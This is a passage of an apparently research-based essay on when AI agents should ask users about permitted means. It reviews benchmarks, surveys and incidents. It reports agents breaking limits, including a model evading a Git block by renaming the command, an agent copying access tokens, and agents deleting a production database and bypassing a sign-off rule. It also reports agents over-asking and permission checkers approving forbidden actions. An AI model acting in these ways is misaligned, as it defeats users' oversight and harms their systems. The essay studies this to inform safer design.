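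The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes and went beyond the stated scope on its own initiative in 10.20%. Tang and colleagues traced 15.36% of all episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. (An episode can have several labels.) They attributed about 74% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, so the agent would have learned nothing new by asking in those cases.

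"Constraint" is again a broad word. It covers destructive commands that the developer hadn't authorised, an agent that turned a minimal database change into a full migration, and agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Those last agents broke a constraint by asking too much, so more broken constraints don't always mean that agents should have asked more.

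A question would have been more useful in the cases of overreach. Tang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns. In one, a developer asks for an explanation, and the agent takes this as permission to change the code. In the other, the developer sets a narrow task, and the agent adds infrastructure that nobody wanted. The agent could quickly settle the first kind by asking, "Do you want me to change this, or only explain it?"

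Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage to a system in only 11 episodes (0.07%). In most of these, the agent crossed an explicit authorization boundary, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Eleven cases are too few to generalise from with much confidence, but they suggest that the worst outcomes in these logs happened mainly because agents ignored limits, and less often because they lacked information.

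Tang and colleagues' counts probably understate breaches of unstated limits, because developers can't object to something they haven't noticed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied automated judges to 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and internal coding-agent traffic. It covers other topics, such as agents that overstate their success.

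### Unstated limits and broken ones

Developers of the models report similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents that describe how a new model behaved in testing and early use. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, quote three of these cards from 2026:

- Moonshot reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request.
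- Anthropic reports rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in pursuit of some version of the user's goal. In one case a safety script blocked Git, the version-control program, and the model got past the block by giving the command another name.
- OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running. A user had asked it only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, it copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

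Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring internal use. The cases show that the behaviour happens outside artificial tests, but they can't be used to rank the three models.

They also involve different failures. In OpenAI's account of the token case, the user had set a narrow task and the agent widened it. If nobody had told the agent whether it could move credentials between machines, asking would have given the user a chance to refuse. In the Git case, the block had already made the limit clear. The agent could have asked the user to lift the limit, but it didn't need to ask whether there was one. Even a written prohibition doesn't always stop an agent. In Lim and Neo's own tests, which continue real SWE-chat sessions, Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protections after an explicit ban, while two other models stopped.

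The best-known example of an agent breaking a limit is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's later admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". An agent's later account is poor evidence of why it acted. But the agent was already under instruction to make no changes, so asking whether changes were allowed would only have got it the same instruction again. It could still have asked for an exception, which the person who imposed the freeze could have granted. An agent that disregards a freeze is unlikely to ask for exceptions reliably, so the remedy has to include better compliance or a technical block on the database.

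An incident at Amazon is harder to classify. The company's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access when it bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. If the agent had no information about the sign-off rule, asking might have revealed it. If it had that information, the case resembles Replit's.

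Wang and colleagues' taxonomy would not separate these possibilities. They sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred both when users were closely involved and when agents worked largely alone. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that reached or acted beyond what users understood they had delegated, whether the agent broke a rule or never learned of one. Incident reports also rarely record what approvals an agent needed, so it is hard to tell how many of these incidents a question would have prevented. The collection contains only failures, so it leaves out every case in which an agent asked, was told "no" and stopped.

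## What do requesters leave unsaid, and what do human workers ask?

Developers usually tell a coding agent how to test and build their software, but far fewer seem to write down what it must not do. When researchers invite people to set limits in advance, most prefer to decide case by case. Agents therefore often start work without knowing their limits. A person in the same position wouldn't know them either, but it isn't clear whether people ask about permission more often than agents do, because some of the most detailed research on the questions people ask uses a drawing game in which nothing is forbidden.

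### Rules in standing instruction files

Many software projects contain an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the coding tool loads at the start of every session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files and sorted the contents of 332 by hand. Of those 332, 75.9% contained testing procedures and 63.0% explained how to build and run the software, but only 14.8% dealt with security.

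The 14.8% is for a category that covers the security of the software itself, so it is not a count of limits on the agent. Those limits can appear in other sections. For example, one project's testing section includes an order never to cancel a test run.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to counting limits. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for wording such as "never", "must" and "ask before", then used a language model to pick out the rules whose violation could do harm, for example by exposing data or bypassing a required approval. There were 870 such rules, spread across 201 of the files (about 42%). The largest groups concerned authorization and approval (290), destructive commands (248) and secrets such as passwords (140).

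The true share of files is probably higher, because the keyword search found only about two thirds of the rules in a hand-checked sample and the model then missed about a third of those it was shown. On the other hand, some of the 870 govern the code rather than the agent's conduct, such as a ban on one module using another's database layer. At least half of the 201 files had no more than two of these rules. So limits are fairly common in instruction files, but apparently less common than build and test instructions. (The two samples differ, since most of Yan's projects had no stars on GitHub, whereas Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues required at least five.)

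Some limits have nothing to do with security. In an example from *ContextCov* (2026), the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code bans one command for compiling TypeScript. An agent couldn't work out the ban from the goal, because the command looks like an obvious way to reach it.

Developers tend to add such instructions as they go. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 edits to instruction files and found that 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. They think developers extend the files as new requirements come up. If so, a young project's file will lack some rules that its owner would agree with immediately.

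### What individual requests leave out

Requests for single tasks also tend to focus on the result. One developer surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) usually gives agents just the task details, but added that "sometimes I need to specify the steps". People can leave out parts of the target too. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic coding requests, notes that users may omit how the repaired software should behave, or why they want a new feature, sometimes because they haven't decided.

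Paying clients also leave requirements unsaid. *SWE-Clar* (2026) contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The clients' first requests were incomplete, so the researchers used a language model to recover the requirements critical to delivery from conversations between client and freelancer. This selection would miss a limit on how the freelancer could work if it didn't affect the product. The researchers also removed any dependence on client accounts and external deployment, where a freelancer would be likely to need permission.

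An omission matters less if the agent guesses correctly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote 60 plausible requirements for three writing and advice tasks and left half of each task's requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveller if the weather is bad.

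Limits on means often have this conditional form. "Ask before deleting anything in production" matters only if the task involves such a deletion, and the person writing the request may not expect it to. The models in this experiment (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are old, and current ones probably guess better. But the suggested reason for the low figure, that corner cases are hard to predict, applies to requesters as much as to models.

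Listing every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. Huang and colleagues advise people short of time to state the limits first, then the intended result, then the context, but they haven't tested this advice.

### Which actions people want to approve

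Software practitioners have firm views about permissions when asked. Of the 107 people who answered questions about what they would grant an agent in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant administrator rights, and 23.4% would never allow deletion. Two thirds would be less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task.

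Nearly all of these practitioners (98.1%) were also more willing to grant read-only access, but this preference can conflict with their caution about sensitive data. In the sales report example, querying the payroll database is read-only but exposes sensitive data. An agent that treated reading as safe would break a limit that most of these practitioners set.

Other groups make similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults and found that they separate how much of a task an AI should carry out from where humans should keep authority. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. When they regretted delegating something, it was because the agent had done something unauthorised, not because its output was wrong.

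People may also want to confirm an agent's work for reasons that have little to do with permission. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points instead of at the end, and most agreed that this reduced errors and saved time.

These are mostly stated attitudes, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observed what people did. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Before starting, 35 of the participants set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

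Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the request, they approved 133 of 199. Even with a form and only four decisions to make, they mostly declined to set their limits in advance. Many requesters seem to want to see the specific case before they decide, so their silence about means is not always an oversight. Deciding later only works if something prompts the agent to ask.

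The other 78 participants set no rules and gave a decision on all seven actions. Their answers varied widely:

| Action beyond the request | Participants who allowed it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 86% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 44% |
| Read private messages | 40% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 36% |
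| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 26% |

No real money or data was at stake, so participants may have approved more than they would with their own accounts. An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, either, since the user may have been glad to be offered travel insurance they hadn't requested.

### The parallel in requirements engineering

Software engineers have long studied incomplete requests as part of requirements elicitation, the work of finding out what a client needs. They distinguish functional requirements, which describe what a system does, from non-functional ones, which cover constraints on the system and qualities such as speed. Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice*, asked 103 practitioners whether they agreed with claims from earlier research. Most agreed that elicitation focuses on functional requirements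 and that many quality requirements remain undiscovered. *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (2016) cites interviews at two Swedish organisations, where quality requirements were hard to elicit because people concentrated on functions.

Respondents from the railway sector, however, tended to reject both claims. Strict safety rules may force people there to raise the subject, although Vogelsang and colleagues didn't collect reasons. Their survey records opinions, so it doesn't show how many requirements of each type projects missed.

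This is only a loose parallel to the neglect of permissible means. "The page must load within a second" is a quality requirement, but it describes the finished product and so belongs to the target. "Don't copy customer records to the test server" is a limit on means, and the survey deliberately excluded constraints and requirements about process. The research suggests that people eliciting requirements neglect the less visible parts of the target. It is plausible that they also neglect limits on means, but the research doesn't show this.

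Language models are similarly uneven interviewers. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 planned websites, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the requirements the client hadn't stated, and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8%. DeepSeek found nearly half of the unstated requirements about interaction and content, but only 1% of those about visual style.

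The models' only job was to ask questions, so a general reluctance to interrupt can't explain why they missed style almost entirely. A model can evidently overlook a whole category of requirement while asking sensible questions about others. However, all three of Jin and colleagues' categories concern the target rather than permissions, and no human interviewers attempted the same scenarios.

*LLMREI* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its interviewing chatbot elicited up to 73.7% of requirements and made about as many common mistakes as a human interviewer. However, that percentage counts all requirements, whereas Jin and colleagues counted only those missing from the client's first description. The chatbot was also evaluated on only two development scenarios.

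Agents also seem to have trouble noticing missing information in documents. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), agents reviewing software proposals were better at checking existing statements for ambiguity or inconsistency than at recognising what a proposal did not specify. They met only 22.8% of the criteria for omissions.

### What human followers ask about

In the game CoDraw, one player describes a picture and the other, who can't see it, rebuilds it from a gallery of 28 pieces of clip art and may ask questions. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023) gives the instruction in its title as an example of one that would make a person check before acting. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (2024) reports that most questions in the game call for a yes or no, so they have the same form as approval requests. But a player who asks whether the dog should really wear the glasses is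 asking about the target.

The formal description of the game has no place for any other kind. In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, the problem of what to ask about is a function

*f*(*oᵢ*, *s*) → [0, 1],

which takes an object *oᵢ* from the gallery and the current state *s* of the game, and gives the probability that the player should ask about that object. *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (2023) likewise assumes that an instruction needs no clarification once it contains all the necessary details of the objects it mentions. This is reasonable for CoDraw, because the player can do little except arrange clip art and none of it belongs to anyone else.

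CoDraw therefore can't show whether people ask less about means than about the target. Freelancers' conversations with clients would be better evidence, because the work can involve real accounts and other people's data. *SWE-Clar* had such conversations but used them to recover product requirements. For a direct comparison, researchers could give human workers the AM-Bench tasks, including the restricted tools, and sort their questions into those about the target and those about means. Without a comparison like this, we can't say whether the agents' ask rate for missing constraints is low by human standards.

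### When silence counts as permission

Human workers don't ask about every step, and few employers would want them to. In agency law, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The agent has implied authority to do what is necessary or incidental to the task, as the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes. An assistant preparing the sales report can therefore open the sales system without asking.

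Whether the assistant can open the payroll database is much less clear. The commissions are necessary for the report, but most office workers would expect a company to restrict salary data, and would wonder whether the manager had thought about it. An assistant with that doubt can no longer reasonably believe that the manager would agree, and should ask. Implied authority doesn't extend to the colleague's login, because a manager can't pass on a permission they don't have.

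By this standard, the agents in AM-Bench had less excuse for not asking when the ban was ambiguous than when it was missing, because an agent can see from even a loosely worded ban that the requester wants to keep something private.

Usefulness alone is also a poor guide to what a principal would allow. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant offered to call the airport and to read bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Both would have helped with the trip, but among participants who set no rules, 86% allowed the call and only 38% allowed access to the transactions.

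An agent could predict the answer instead of asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in various situations, and built a system to predict their decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, but only 66.9% when it had none of the person's earlier decisions. Even the overall rate means about one wrong decision in seven, which might be tolerable for sharing a home city with a travel site, but not for sharing medical records.

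Economists study what agreements leave unsaid under the heading of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily, and that people interpret them using structures outside the contract, including shared norms. An office temp's contract needn't mention other people's desk drawers, because everyone involved already knows that they are private. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill gaps in the same way. They focus on the reward functions that developers use to specify an AI system's goals, but a request to an agent is incomplete in much the same way.

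Norms can justify not asking even when they forbid something. The temp who leaves the drawers closed needs to ask about them only to request an exception. An agent that understands norms well could therefore ask very few questions and still stay within its limits. The agents in AM-Bench also asked few questions, but they broke ambiguous bans in more than half of runs. Their low ask rates were not harmless, because in many cases they neither asked nor left doubtful material alone.

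Norms also help little with local rules. An agent couldn't infer from general office or programming customs that VS Code's developers ban a particular compile command, or that Amazon requires a second person to approve a certain production change. A new employee would pick up rules like these from colleagues, often without asking. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions has only the request, the instruction files and whatever it can find while working. If nobody has written the rule down, the agent has to ask or risk breaking it.

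## Is a question about means worth its cost?

Asking about means is usually worthwhile when the planned method could do serious harm and the agent has no easy way to avoid it. Asking is worth much less if the requester approves without reading, or if the agent loses the answer before it needs it. We infer this from separate studies, because none of them follows an agent from an unstated limit, through a question and its answer, to the finished task.

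### Do agents keep to a limit once someone states it?

Asking would be pointless if agents ignored the answers. Huang and colleagues found that agents in AM-Bench nearly always followed the limits they could read. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a more direct before-and-after comparison. They studied permission checkers, which are language models that approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each worked through 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, or deleting artifacts and branches. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the scope the benchmark allowed, and the three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of them.

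Of those 143 actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so a better checker could do little about them. Stronger models from the same vendors missed slightly more forbidden actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the harder cases, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Giving the checkers more information about the objects didn't reduce misses overall either. Evidence that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't show whether the user would let the agent delete it.

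The researchers then added a scope statement to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The starting figures differ a little from the first run because the checkers don't always decide the same case the same way. The abstract attributes the improvement to the 132 actions, but the denominators in the results add up to all 143.)

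Finally, the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope statements included. They proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, whereas 91 of 384 runs with the original requests had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These reruns probably show the most that a question could achieve. Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement was complete and correct, and the agents had them from the start. A busy developer might answer less precisely, with something like "just the old ones". The statements also help to identify the target, so the study can't fully separate the effect of obeying a limit from the effect of knowing what to change.

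In one run with scope statements, the Codex checker rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of these 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or bounded. The checker evidently detected the limit but then weighed it against the likely harm, which is the wrong way to treat a side-constraint.

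Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, took the opposite approach and removed permission statements. Their benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, produces harmless jobs in which the agent could easily overstep. In one, the user wants the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, some project files and the only backup of the production passwords. Each job came in two versions that were identical except that one stated what the user had consented to.

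In 76 such pairs run in Claude Code, removing the block raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, another company's model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers chose these pairs to isolate the effect of the consent block, and describe the result as an upper bound. When they randomly varied the wording, files and traps in a larger set of scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Stating a limit therefore seems to matter a great deal in some jobs but very little in many others, which is a reason for agents to ask selectively.

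### How an agent can lose a limit

An answer helps only while the agent still has it. In long sessions, harnesses replace older messages with a summary to save space, and the summary can include the task but omit a limit. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of losing a limit on five models in simulated operations work. In one task, the agent prepared to roll back a faulty software release but had to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent could always finish by permitted means, but a forbidden shortcut was also available.

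Across four such tasks, agents broke no limits in 100 runs with the full original context or in another 100 with a summary that kept the limits. When the summary left the limits out, agents broke them in 87% of runs. But the experimenters removed the limits deliberately, so the 87% doesn't show how often agents break limits for this reason in practice.

In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), language models wrote the summaries. Seven models kept every rule before summarising but broke rules in 30% of runs afterwards. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. Chen set a tight word limit, which probably made the losses worse than usual. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that preserved the rule from 88% to 23%.

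Chen's other results suggest that answers to questions about means would be especially vulnerable. Summarising raised violations by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a spending cap, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models tend to follow the general norms without instruction, but they can learn a company's rules only from the context. Violations also rose by 50 points when a user had stated the rule in the conversation, but didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that harnesses normally preserve. An answer to a clarification request would usually arrive in the conversation. Chen reduced violations to 0% by putting the rule back after every summary.

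Prohibitions may weaken even without a summary. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a list of things to include in every response and things to avoid. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed a similar pattern, but Gemma 4 didn't. All the rules concerned formatting, and Gamage has yet to test limits with real consequences. If the pattern holds for those, an agent could forget what it learned about the permissible means while still remembering the target.

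Pressure to finish can also make an agent more likely to break a rule it still has. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes three operations tasks in which the agent could not carry out the user's instruction without breaking a documented rule. Agents broke the rule more often when they were instructed to persist. The rate fell when a user asked questions during the work, but not when the user stayed quiet. Because the agent already has the rule, as in the Replit case, its only permitted options are to report the conflict or ask for an exception.

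### Acting, avoiding or asking

Whether a question is worth its cost depends on what the agent would do without it. Suppose the agent preparing the sales report plans to take the commission figures from the payroll database. It could go ahead, find a route that is certainly allowed, or ask the manager. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the planned method is forbidden.
- *L* is the loss if the agent uses a forbidden method.
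- *d* is the extra cost of the safe route.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

The expected costs are then

acting = *pL*

safe route = *d*

asking = *c* + *pd*

The last line assumes that the manager answers correctly and the agent obeys. The agent always bears the burden of asking, but it takes the safe route only if the manager refuses, which happens with probability *p*.

We can compare the agent's options by how many minutes of the manager's time each takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the payroll data is off limits, and that sorting out a breach would take 100 minutes. Using the data without asking then takes 0.1 × 100 = 10 minutes on average. The safe route, leaving the commissions blank for the manager to fill in, takes 5 minutes. Answering a question takes 1 minute, and the manager has to fill in the commissions only if the data is off limits, so asking takes 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 minutes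 on average. The agent should therefore ask.

Now suppose the sales folder already contains an approved export of the commissions that takes only a minute to check, so *d* is 1. Acting still costs 10, but the safe route costs 1 and asking costs 1.1. The agent should use the export without asking the manager.

In general, asking beats the safe route when *c* < (1 − *p*)*d*, and beats acting when *c* < *p*(*L* − *d*). With the first set of numbers, asking is the best option for any *p* between about 1% and 80%. Below that range the risk is too small to justify a question, and above it the manager is too likely to refuse. Asking is never the best option if *c* is at least as large as *d*.

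The range is wide enough that the agent needs only a rough estimate of *p*. In Yan's simulated day, participants refused access to their bank transactions far more often than they refused the call to the airport, but with these costs, asking would be worthwhile in both cases.

Deciding whether to ask about means is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. An agent compares the result it expects after hearing an answer with the best result it could expect without one, and checks whether the difference exceeds the cost of asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the probabilities needed for this comparison. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping.

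All of those tasks depend on facts or preferences, so they don't show that models can estimate the chance of a prohibition. The method also did less well when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted it for customer-service tasks in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Task scores were slightly lower than with unlimited asking, and users had to put in slightly more effort.

An agent could also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option by counting the value of a correction alongside the value of an answer. Acting first suits a choice such as the colour of a header, where the user will see a mistake and the agent can fix it quickly. It suits permissible means less well, because the user may never notice a breach and the agent can't undo some breaches, such as reading payroll data.

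The formula is suitable only when the agent is uncertain whether the requester would allow the method. If the agent knows the method is forbidden, *p* is 1 and the expected loss from acting is *L*, so by the formula it should break the rule whenever *L* is smaller than *d*. An agent bound by a side-constraint must not do that, so acting is no longer an option once it knows of the limit.

### What if the agent doesn't obey?

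Let *e* be the chance that a forbidden method goes ahead even though the agent asked about it. The cost of asking becomes

*c* + *p*[(1 − *e*)*d* + *eL*].

In the main experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents that could see the limits and had a forbidden action available still broke the limits in 9.33% of runs. If we use that rate as *e*, asking costs 1 + 0.1 × (0.907 × 5 + 0.093 × 100), or about 2.4, and remains the lowest-cost option. When the limits had been lost from the agent's context, the corresponding rate was 55%. At that rate, asking costs about 6.7, which is more than the 5 for the safe route. Asking and the safe route cost the same when *e* is about 37%.

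Neither rate comes from agents that had asked and been refused, so both are only illustrations. In ten further types of task, the same five models broke no visible limits. But the practitioners' study *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that developers design agents to look for another path when a user denies permission. An agent that is refused access to the payroll database might try the colleague's saved login next, unless the manager's answer covers that too.

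Imperfect obedience matters more as the stakes rise. If the harm from a breach is 1,000 instead of 100, asking is better than the safe route only when *e* is below about 3.5%. If an acceptable safe route exists and there is any real doubt about whether a refusal will be obeyed, the agent should take that route, even when the possible harm is very large.

### How late can the answer arrive?

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of missing information changes during a task. They took 84 incomplete requests from LHAW and supplied the missing details at a set point in each run, whether or not the agent would have asked. They based that point on the number of actions the agent normally needed with the complete request. The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

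| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

On the code repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, information about constraints was most useful early but still helped near the end. This contradicts the abstract's claim that leaving any type of clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking. The decline from 0.81 to 0.68 is uncertain, since it amounts to about four of the 31 combinations of model and task. We can't learn anything about the timing of constraints from MCP-Atlas, because agents did no better there with the complete request than without the missing details.

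These are constraints in LHAW's broad sense, so an agent can often still apply them late, for example by going back and rounding its figures. For permissible means, whether the answer arrives before the action it concerns matters more than how far through the task it arrives.

When the same researchers let agents decide when to ask, in 100 sessions per model, the questions tended to come late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then an agent could easily have opened everything it was going to open.

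Asking at the start avoids this and may also help with the target. In *SWE-Clar*, where agents built software for simulated clients, two models did better when they finished their questions before coding than when they could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked early and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other, the figures were 29 and three. *SWE-Clar* suggests that late answers may repeatedly disrupt the agent's earlier decisions.

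But an agent can't ask at the start about a database it hasn't found yet. It could ask at the start about the systems it expects to need, and ask again if it later finds something it isn't sure it may use.

### What questions cost the requester

The formula depends on *c*, but few products seem to estimate it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compares five widely used coding agents and reports that none publicly documents a meaningful cost of interruption.

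A question can delay the work by much more than the minute it takes to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced an automatic alternative to approval prompts, explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away when the agent stopped at every file write and command. If the agent asks the sales manager a question at nine in the evening, after she has gone home, it could miss the deadline waiting for a reply. The agent can reduce the delay by asking early, or by working on other parts of the report while it waits.

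Zhang and colleagues tested agents that could ask only a limited number of questions. Eight models handled customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already given the answer. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which had taken more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

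Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the attention their questions required by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the task score. Many of the questions were evidently of little use. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. The sessions recorded by Gulati and colleagues fit this, although they don't isolate the effect of asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and completed the task in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and completed it in 11%.

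This kind of limit on questions could be dangerous if it also applied to questions about permission. Once an agent had used up its questions, Zhang and colleagues' system refused any more and the agent carried on without an answer. That is reasonable for a question about which colour the user prefers, but an agent that needs to know whether it may open the payroll database should carry on only by the safe route. The researchers exempted confirmations that company policy required, but that exemption would not cover a limit on means that nobody had stated. Questions about permission do tend to score well on their measure of avoidability, since often only the user can answer them.

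Agents that pause for permission don't necessarily finish less work. In the larger benchmark by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that the researchers describe as asking before it continues. With the same three models, agents overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs in the other three harnesses. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, at 74.8%. However, the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, and the harnesses differ in other ways, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference.

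### Approval by habit

The biggest problem with frequent questions may be that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the source of the often-repeated figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, though it doesn't explain how the company calculated this. The post uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

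Neither percentage shows that users are careless, since a careful reader would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment described in the August post, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

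In the formula, this is another way a forbidden method can go ahead despite a question. If the manager catches only 13.6% of forbidden actions, *e* is 0.864, and asking leads to a loss of about 9.7 in the original example, compared with 10 for acting without asking. At a catch rate of 5%, the loss from asking rises to about 10.5, so the agent would do better not to ask, and better still to take the safe route.

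Real users may be more careful than these testers, whose own files were not at risk in the test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the result would have to be far off for routine prompts to be a dependable source of permission. With the original numbers, asking is better than the safe route only if the requester catches more than about 63% of forbidden actions.

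Tired users also switch the questions off. According to the August post, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative (a few evidently involved both). Besides taking time to answer, an unnecessary question therefore makes the user less likely to see or consider the next one.

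Part of the problem is the form of the prompts. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that users get the most information when they review file edits or whole plans, while most approval prompts show only a raw command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because of the design or the target, but they were reading them. This is a reason to ask one open question, in ordinary language, about which systems the agent may use, rather than ask for approval of each query.

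Automatic checkers reduce the number of prompts, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made its own checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the company's earlier tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already consented to.

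## Why would agents ask less about means?

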